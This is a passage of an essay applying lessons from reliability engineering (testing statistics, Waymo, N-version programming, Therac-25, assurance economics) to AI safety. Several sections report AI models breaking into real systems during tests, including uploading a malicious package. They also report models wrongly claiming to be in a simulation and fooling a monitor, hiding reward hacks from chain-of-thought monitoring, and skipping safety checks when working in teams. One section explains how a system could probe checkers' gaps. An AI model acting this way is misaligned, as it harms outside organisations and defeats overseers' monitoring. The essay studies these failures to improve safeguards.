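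Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some readers had called that complaint a caricature. They found their basic message still valid after 20 years, and some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system for the Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one proposed for a newer British reactor needed 10⁻⁹. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the answers. Littlewood and Strigini were also disappointed that nobody had collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, a gap that matters more now that AI can write such proofs.

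They denied setting a universal limit on what engineers can show. A reactor protection program may have a few lines of code and no operating system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting software, so it would be absurd to expect the same limit for both.

### A million tasks without a failure

An AI company can copy a model cheaply and run thousands of tests at once, so it can gather far more test results than NASA could. If a model completes a million test tasks without a serious failure, the 3/T rule puts its serious failure rate below three per million tasks at 95% confidence. If customers then give it a billion tasks a day, that limit still allows up to 3,000 serious failures a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the company would need three billion tests without a serious failure.

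Three billion tests is a lot, but perhaps not impossible. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work during one investigation in 2026. Running enough tests may be easier than making them meet the required conditions.

Estimating a failure rate from clean test results assumes that the testers notice every failure. People can't read a million transcripts carefully, so another AI model usually checks them. If the checker notices only half of the serious failures, a million clean results show a rate below six per million. If it notices one in 100, the limit rises to 300 per million, or up to 300,000 failures a day for a system that does a billion tasks a day. A checker is most likely to miss that many failures when the failing model also gives a convincing explanation of why nothing is wrong.

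The tests must also resemble real use. Ladkin insists that the inputs must occur in the same proportions in both. He gives the example of critical software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records may show years of faultless operation because that combination never occurred. If it occurs occasionally at a new customer's site, the software will occasionally fail there, even though all the other inputs match the records.

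Testers of a general-purpose model have only a rough idea of what customers will ask it. They may also generate a million tasks by varying a thousand templates, in which case the results mostly show how the model handles those thousand templates. Once the model is on sale, customers give it new tools and longer tasks, and some people deliberately look for requests that the tests left out. The calculated figure of three per million therefore applies only to the test tasks.

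### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless taxis are about the best case for gathering safety evidence from use. They do one job in known cities, accidents are usually obvious, and there are good records of how often human drivers crash. By Waymo's own analysis, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

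Waymo compares itself with human drivers in the same counties, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and publishes the underlying data. The law also requires crash reports. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found 68% fewer such crashes per mile than for human drivers across four cities, though in Austin Waymo did worse than human drivers. The exact percentage depends on the method and the period, but the reduction in crashes looks real.

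Deaths are harder to assess because they are much rarer. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. If Waymo had driven its 271 million miles without any deaths, the 3/T rule would put its rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human average. Even a perfect record would only just show that Waymo was no worse than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

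To show directly that deaths had also fallen by about 80%, Waymo would need some 1.5 billion miles without a death. A fleet that achieved exactly that reduction would on average be involved in three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. If deaths really were down by 80%, roughly 600 million miles would probably be enough to show merely that Waymo had a lower death rate than human drivers. These figures are approximate because they are based on the national average, which includes motorways and country roads where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

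The serious injuries do provide indirect evidence about deaths. On ordinary roads, whatever prevents serious injuries tends to prevent deaths too, and a 95% reduction is so large that deaths could fall by much less and still fall substantially. This inference would fail if driverless cars had a new kind of accident that was rare but unusually deadly, and three serious crashes are too few to rule that out.

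Software updates weaken the evidence a little further, because Waymo combines the miles driven by all its versions. Human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes in five million miles, so if a new version drove that far, Waymo would soon notice if it were no safer than they are. Five million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 60 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 50 times the human average. Waymo therefore approves each version on the basis of a safety case and simulations, and uses the crash record to check afterwards that this process works.

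The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too little on freeways to compare. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Several cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one before it had a remedy.

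The good record on city streets does not contradict the trouble on freeways. A car that enters a closed road without hitting anything does not appear in the crash statistics, and no number of miles on city streets would show how it behaves at a freeway closure. This is a small and fairly harmless example of distribution shift.

### Releasing a system gradually

Waymo started with a few cars in a few places and expanded as its record grew. The company cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which deploying driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. On this view, a developer doesn't need all the evidence in advance because it can collect the rest from limited use.

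Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest that society might accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life. They would want people to treat this openly as a political decision about risk, and not to stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

Under their 1993 formula, the chance of a first failure over a given amount of use is the same whether a system is released gradually or all at once. For an observer who knows only that the system has run for T hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail by the time its total use doubles. If each step of a gradual release adds 5% to the total use so far, the chance of a failure in any one step is only about 5%, but doubling the total takes about 14 steps, and the chance of a failure during those steps is again about one half. The advantage of gradual release is that the first failure may happen while the system has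 few users and the developer can still stop and repair it.

That advantage depends on people noticing the failure and being able to recover from it. The steps also have to be similar enough that people can learn about the next stage from experience with the current one. Littlewood and Strigini consider stepwise improvement good practice when each change is small, engineers understand how the parts interact, and every version stays in service long enough to build a convincing record. They warn that some large programs eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to make them worse as better. AI developers often replace the whole model at once. METR found that progress at Anthropic was accelerating, and if that continues, each version will have less time to build its record.

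In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes considers the argument for gradual release as an objection to his own view. If developers could run unlimited low-stakes tests of exactly the thing they care about, they could rely on trial and error instead of the deep understanding he demands. According to this objection, AI improves gradually, so each generation serves as a low-stakes test for the next.

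He replies that the AIs he expects will communicate directly with each other and keep learning for what would be centuries to them. He can't see how anyone could think this resembles a safe test environment, and he thinks it makes no difference whether such AIs arrive gradually or suddenly. He compares the situation to fearing that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not make the full-sized bomb safe to try.

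The comparison works for dangers that give no sign below some threshold, but many faults of AI models appear even at small scale. If a model invents legal citations or deletes the wrong files, a thousand early users will discover the fault before a hundred million others encounter it, and the developer can repair it. Gradual release is a sensible policy for such faults, whether or not Byrnes is right about the long run.

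His reply is much stronger when the harm depends on an opportunity the system did not have at any earlier stage. If a model has never been able to copy itself beyond its developer's control, there is no record of what it does when it can. Smaller steps can narrow the difference between one stage and the next, but if the first failure at the new stage is irreversible, developers can't use what they learn from it to make a later step safer.

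### Tests that turned out to be real

In 2026 some of Anthropic's tests accidentally affected systems in real use. The company was running "capture the flag" exercises, built by an outside partner, in which a model has to break into a target computer and find hidden text. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but the partner's set-up had left the connection open, and models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic was able to contact two of the first three organisations affected, and neither had noticed the break-in, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

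Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task but broke into outside systems anyway. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake.

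Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not. Anthropic edited what the model could see and reran it from points in the transcript. When the edits made the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' statements.

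Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It says that building tests representative of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on the choice of tests. The search of 481 million transcripts found nothing as bad beyond the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Neither figure is a failure rate in normal use, because the transcripts came from many models doing mostly unrelated tasks, and the simulation used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic can't estimate the rate for customers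 because it doesn't know how often they create similar conditions.

Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated runs. In every case, they first wrote, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Mythos 5 had written the same about the real internet, so these statements give little reassurance that the models would behave well if they thought the harm was real. A test cannot establish what a model would do in a situation it believed was real if the model can tell, or merely assumes, that it is being tested.

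Checking the results failed in the way described earlier. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Other monitors did better, and Anthropic says its new system for blocking such actions as they happen catches them reliably.

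Even a direct comparison before release did not give Anthropic strong enough evidence to choose the right version of Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task had no legitimate solution. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake, since later experiments indicated that such exercises reduce the biased reasoning.

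This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which made the models, though it published the full Mythos 5 transcript and has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic points out that the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards on its commercial products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary customers will see such behaviour, but much better evidence that a system can pass its pre-release tests and still have a serious fault.

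### Could understanding the model replace testing?

Byrnes proposes gaining a deep understanding of the system instead of testing it more. Littlewood and Strigini's analysis partly supports him, because a good theory of the system is the obvious source of the strong prior belief that their observer lacks. If researchers could show that nothing inside a model would lead it to attack a stranger's computer, they would not need billions of tests to make that claim believable.

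Interpretability research once aimed at roughly this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into meaningful components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress.

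Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making progress, so the new priorities don't mean that the field has failed. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, although Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing because people who check only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

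But Byrnes wants evidence, before release, of how a model will behave in situations it has never met. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity is instead a safeguard during use, which can catch a bad action as it begins. In the investigation of the Mythos 5 incident, the internal evidence only weakly suggested that the model's statements might be more confident than its internal state, even though the researchers were studying it after the event and already knew where to look.

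Interpretability tools also need to be tested. Suppose a company wants to claim that its detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 cases of a model planning to deceive someone. Under the 3/T rule, it would have to test the detector on 3,000 known cases, and the detector would have to catch all of them. Researchers have few natural examples, so they would have to create most of the cases by training or instructing models to deceive. A detector that recognises these cases might still miss deception that arises on its own, which is another distribution shift problem.

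Engineers test programs even when they can read every line of the code. Ladkin describes developers who assured their assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation. It had no function that used location, and they had deliberately avoided the dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. The test revealed a dependency the developers didn't know about. Better interpretability could make AI tests much more informative by giving researchers predictions to check, but it would probably not make the tests unnecessary.

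### Relying less on the software

Littlewood and Strigini also rely on separate safeguards when nobody can show that software is reliable enough. They cite 1991 draft guidance that told engineers at British nuclear plants never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

For a general-purpose model, the rule would mean assuming one serious failure in 10,000 tasks even if a million tests had found none. At a billion tasks a day, that is 100,000 failures. If the developer wanted no more than one a day to cause harm, the other safeguards could miss at most one failure in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to test the safeguards on 300,000 realistic failures, and they would have to catch every one. The safeguards would also have to work in the situations where the model fails, which engineers have learned not to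 assume. Butler and Finelli doubted that even separately written versions of the same program could be relied on to work where the others fail.

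## Do redundancy and independent safeguards still work?

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by installing more parts than they need. Suppose the chemical vessel has two shutdown channels, each with its own gauge, electronics and valve, and each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. Either channel can stop the feed on its own, so the vessel is in danger only when both fail on the same demand. If the failures are unrelated, that happens once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

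The multiplication is valid only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that the failure of one channel does not change the other's chance of failing. Suppose instead that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the electronics room or a technician who miscalibrates both gauges. The pair then fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Nearly all of those failures come from the shared causes, so a third channel would hardly help if the same causes could disable it too.

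Physical separation removes many shared causes of failure. Butler and Finelli accept that it is reasonable to assume hardware failures are independent when the hardware has separate housings and power supplies. Separation does not protect against a fault in a program, because every copy of the program contains it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy. Separate teams write several programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Two programs are enough if the system has a safe state to switch to. Swedish State Railways ran two in the Gothenburg area, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Proponents hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so their programs would fail independently.

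Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities 3,000 miles apart wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests and then ran on a million more. A 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

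Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level by a wide margin.

Some of the shared mistakes are understandable. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a programmer can look at the angle they form. More than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it might also be 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but sometimes fails because a computer's precision is limited. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer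 in the group made several of the common mistakes.

Voting still helped. According to figures the two researchers published later, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Redundancy therefore made the system about 17 times more reliable, rather than the more than 600 times expected from multiplying the probabilities.

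### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They thought the programming process had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and they pointed to their own six-program study, in which identical faults were rare.

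Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than their critics' programs, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The critics had also used students. More importantly, the six-program study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as had happened in the 27 programs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested for coincident failures in 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

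In *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), Bishop agrees that nobody can assume independence, but he suspects that the interceptor program was close to a worst case. It combines many conditions with a logical "or", so an internal error usually has no effect on the output. The error shows only on inputs where all the other conditions are false, and those inputs are the same for every version. The process used to develop the programs also mattered. In the NASA experiment, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate by a factor of only four on average, compared with a single program. In a later experiment with a stricter process and much more testing, voting reduced it by a factor of about 13, largely because the programs had fewer faults to share.

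Bishop concludes that separately written programs give the most confidence when each one is probably already free of faults. They don't protect against a wrong requirement, though. If three teams had each written a version of MCAS to Boeing's requirements, all three versions would have relied on the same single sensor.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others and tend to be hard for every programmer.

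Suppose two programs each fail 10% of the time on a difficult 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. On a difficult input, both fail with a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%. Since only 1% of inputs are difficult, both fail together once in 10,000 inputs. This matches the result for the two channels with a shared cause, although here the programmers made their mistakes separately. If the first program has failed, the input must be difficult, so the second program's chance of failing is 10% instead of 0.1%.

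| | If failures were independent | With 1% difficult inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Both of two fail | 1 in a million | 100 in a million |
| At least two of three fail | 3 in a million | 280 in a million |

Let θ be the share of the programs people might have written that would fail on a given input. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ² across inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. The first term is the chance of joint failure if the programs failed independently, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. In the example, the two terms are 0.000001 and 0.000099, so uneven difficulty accounts for 99% of the joint failures. Averaged over many pairs of programs, failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt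 and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Voting can make errors more likely. If 60% of programs would get an input wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and a larger vote is wrong more often. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a plausible-looking spread of difficulty in which one program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. A designer who assumed independence would calculate that five programs were enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would actually take 17.

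Bishop describes more hopeful later work by Littlewood and Miller, who pointed out that programs developed by different methods may have difficulty with different inputs. The programs could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Nuclear engineers aim for something similar when they protect a reactor with shutdown rods, boron in the cooling water and a concrete containment building, since a mistake in the design of the rods is unlikely to be repeated in the design of the building.

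### Why testing cannot settle it

Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible test could support an aircraft manufacturer's claim that its own two programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the pair for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure. If they then concluded that the programs were independent, they would overestimate the time between joint failures by a factor of 1,000.

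Ruling this out would require running the programs together for about as long as it takes to prove the whole system's reliability directly, and redundancy was supposed to make that test unnecessary. Experiments can therefore refute independence in moderately reliable programs but can't confirm it in extremely reliable ones. A general theory of joint failures wouldn't solve the problem, since somebody would have to check the theory on many extremely reliable systems, each for more than 100,000 years.

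A second program can still help. Bloomfield and Rushby think diversity probably makes a system a good deal safer but adds much less to confidence in a particular figure for its safety.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen when a manufacturer removes an independent safeguard. It treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target between the beam and the patient. The danger was that the strong beam could fire without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

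Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation. In two cases in Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake, then quickly changed the entry to electrons. If the change came within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the program did not register it.

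The Therac-20's software contained the same fault. On that machine it had blown fuses but hurt nobody, because hardware interlocks kept the beam off. Years of safe treatment with the Therac-20 were evidence that the software and interlocks were safe together, but little evidence of how the software would behave alone. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification.

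Suppose a program creates the dangerous state once in 10,000 treatments and an interlock fails to catch it once in 1,000 times. With the interlock, there is one overdose in 10 million treatments. A hospital that does 10,000 treatments a year would probably never see one, and its managers might decide the interlock was an unnecessary expense. Without the interlock, they could expect about one overdose a year. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing.

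### Copies of one model

Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if 27 students at two universities made the same mistakes, 27 programs from one language model will probably share more mistakes.

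The same worry applies when one AI model checks another. Two copies of a model have identical parameters, so they are more like a part and an identical spare with the same fault than like two separate teams. Even a different model may fail for the same reason if it relies on the same information, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation.

AI safeguards still fail often enough to measure, which gives AI developers an advantage over aircraft makers. Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 10,000 known cases of misbehaviour. If their misses were independent, about one case would get past both, but the developer can count the actual number. If 40 cases get past both, the pair misses 0.4%, and the second monitor has cut the misses by 60% instead of 99%. The count applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour in the test, but it is far better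 than multiplying 1% by 1%. Butler and Finelli's objection applies again once the monitors are so good that nobody can find the cases they both miss.

### Failures that are not accidents

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that better counting would not address the main problem, because safety engineering assumes that failures are mostly random. An array of hard disks protects data because several disks seldom fail at once. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, reveals accidental damage because a damaged file almost never matches its original checksum. But someone who alters the file on purpose can compute a new checksum. The worry is that an AI pursuing a goal would act like that person and steer towards whatever gets past the safeguards, so combinations of failures that had looked almost impossible would keep happening.

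Two checkers give much less protection against a system that has learned which cases they find difficult. Suppose two AI checkers each independently miss 10% of the bad actions in a difficult 1% of cases, and miss nothing elsewhere. Accidental bad actions get past both once in 10,000 times. If the system acts only in the difficult cases, its bad actions get past both once in 100 times. If it can keep trying different actions, it will more likely than not succeed within 70 attempts, and it can then repeat the one that worked. The system doesn't need to intend this, because if developers train a model on whether its work passes the checkers, training will favour whatever the checkers miss.

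Safety engineers can fairly reply that this describes only part of their discipline. The IEC's standards distinguish design faults from random breakdowns, and the debate over N-version programming was about faults that are not random. Engineers also plan for sabotage. British government guidance on combining safety and security uses the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". Bloomfield and Rushby explain that nuclear designers define *design basis events*, the worst credible challenges a plant must withstand, such as the largest tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit the reactor building. *Design basis threats* extend the idea to attackers.

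Against a deliberate opponent, engineers rely on something the opponent lacks rather than on chance. To protect a file from tampering, they replace the checksum with a cryptographic signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key. The bank's daily limit on the payment agent works similarly, because the agent has no access to the bank's settings. A checker can also have a much simpler job than the system it checks, as the vessel's guard does, which leaves far fewer gaps for an opponent to find.

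Engineering has more to offer than the critics conclude, although they are right that multiplying failure rates is worthless against a system that looks for gaps. Their argument is stronger against the design basis threat, which requires someone to write down what the attacker can do. People can do that for an agent with one bank account and no other access, but not with much confidence for an AI that is more capable than they are and works across many systems. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call resilience to threats beyond the design basis "a more formidable challenge".

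### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Safeguards that would each work well alone can share a weakness because of how people organise them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents of the same kind. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

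In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. With two weaker models the gap was 5 points or less, though on another task the most capable model had the smallest gap.

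Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's work, using dedicated reviewers, the programmers or the manager. They tested each arrangement with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and also tried a group chat. None of these safeguards reliably closed the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These behaviours statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap on this task. The agents mostly stayed within the part of the job the manager had given them, which is usually what people want from an agent.

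A single agent on the same model did better than the group, so the shared weakness lay more in the organisation than in the model. When eight reviewers each assume that somebody else is checking the whole program, they share a common cause of failure. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file, helped with most models, but unevenly. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious, and did little to increase testing.

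All the agents in the study were Claude models, and each team used only one model, so it is unclear whether reviewers built on a different model would have caught more. The same behaviours also explained the gap less well on a second programming task. But the study's main result would be familiar to people who work on a chemical site, where the IEC wants an assessor with enough authority that managers take their objections seriously.

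### A penalty that spoiled the evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for misbehaviour, usually with another model. This safeguard depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. One kind of misbehaviour is a *reward hack*, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for reward hacks also affected the model's written reasoning.

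Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the run, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. It also reports that the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking really rose by about a quarter, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

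In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

An engineer could make the same mistake with the vessel by training the neural network that controls the feed with a reward whenever the shutdown's gauge reads low. If the network finds a way to run the pump that lowers the reading but not the pressure, it will learn to run the pump that way. The network will then appear to perform better, but the shutdown will no longer act when it should. The engineer would do better to train the network on a different gauge from the one the shutdown uses. AI developers can likewise leave at least one monitor out of training and periodically check it against misbehaviour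 they have found by other means.

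## Why safety assurance is hard to sell

A second gauge on the vessel, or an AI monitor that developers leave out of training, costs money and does nothing the customer would notice on an ordinary day. Mike Dodds has spent years asking companies to pay for formal verification, an especially strict kind of assurance. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, he looks back on many sales calls, most of which ended without a project.

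Dodds writes as a seller, but he mostly doesn't blame customers. He thinks companies weigh costs against benefits fairly sensibly, and that many of the projects he would have liked to do would not have been worth the cost. His view is easier to believe because it is awkward for Galois to publish.

### What Galois heard from its customers

The benefits of a proof come late. Suppose a customer has read about formal verification and asks what Galois could do in three months for $100,000. Galois could only write some definitions for that money, so Dodds would suggest something like a year and $800,000 instead. Most customers did not call back. Even a customer who agreed would have little to show for the money until Galois had proved the main theorem. Tests are worse at reaching a very high standard, but a programmer can write a few in an afternoon and probably find a bug.

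The National Research Council's *Critical Code* (2010), a report on American military software, describes a similar problem with assurance evidence in general. Developers have to do the work long before they benefit from it. The report found that teams who test and analyse their code as they write it can produce evidence along the way and benefit sooner, though for many years people thought the delay was unavoidable.

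Many companies have also *priced in* their bugs, meaning that they expect some failures and have budgeted for them. Extra correctness is worth almost nothing to them, so any tool that costs money or slows down the programmers is too expensive. Dodds was surprised to hear this even from makers of aircraft and vehicles. Some of them had a respectable reason, because they had designed the system to cope with bugs. The owners of the chemical vessel could say the same, since with a good shutdown they don't need a flawless control program.

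One of Dodds's colleagues talked to a leader at a high-assurance systems company about making its product more correct. The leader wasn't interested. The company believed that its product was already more reliable and secure than its competitor's, and it did not win or lose sales because of either quality. New methods would have required training and slowed development, with no benefit that the company could see.

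The company did have a strong commercial reason to want easier compliance testing. It could not sell the product without compliance testing, and its engineers had to write millions of tests themselves, which delayed releases and made the jobs hard to fill. But it had no commercial reason to want a more correct product. Dodds found this difference baffling at first, because compliance testing is supposed to be about correctness and security.

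Customers who do want a proof may not understand what they are buying, which can be a theorem a thousand lines long in a language they can't read. When Galois verified parts of AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library, it wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs meant. Caveats like these tend to get lost as the result is passed along within a company. The engineers simplify them, the chief technology officer leaves them out, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. Nobody has lied, but the customer will be furious if someone then finds a bug that the proof never covered.

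The price is also hard to predict. Galois proved the AWS LibCrypto results first for a fixed set of key sizes and then for any size. The two proofs looked very similar, but the second took nearly as much work as the first.

Cheaper methods are often a better first purchase than a proof. If a customer with no test suite asks whether a proof is the best thing to buy, Dodds has to admit that it isn't. Amazon's library was a good candidate for proof because people had already audited its code for years, but few organisations are both that careful and that rich.

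All this comes from one company's experience of selling one expensive method, and a company that turns down a proof may still spend heavily on safety. Companies do buy assurance, mainly as testing and inspection. The National Research Council cites studies that put assurance at 30 to 50% of the total cost of most software projects, but it argued that the assurance companies buy still falls short of what many critical systems need.

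How hard assurance is to sell also depends on the product. The blog post *In defence of correctness* (ploeh, 2026) accepts that correctness can seem irrelevant to a business that sells advertising and wants to keep people on its site, but objects that not all software is like that. An advertising company can change a page and see within a week whether people stay longer, but the maker of a shutdown system can't learn from a week of watching its customers whether a once-in-a-thousand-years accident has become less likely.

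### Why careful sellers lose out

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applies Akerlof's argument to computer security. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only the bad ones are for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Many people may be willing to pay $3,000 for a good car, but no seller can convince them that they are getting one.

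Safety assurance has the same problem. Two suppliers might offer a controller for the vessel's shutdown, both promising "rigorous verification" in their brochures, when one spent the equivalent of $500 a unit on checking and the other spent nothing. A plant owner who can't tell the difference won't pay $500 more, so the careful supplier has to accept a lower profit or check less. Buyers of used cars learn something when the cars break down, but a badly checked shutdown controller may sit idle for years before anyone needs it.

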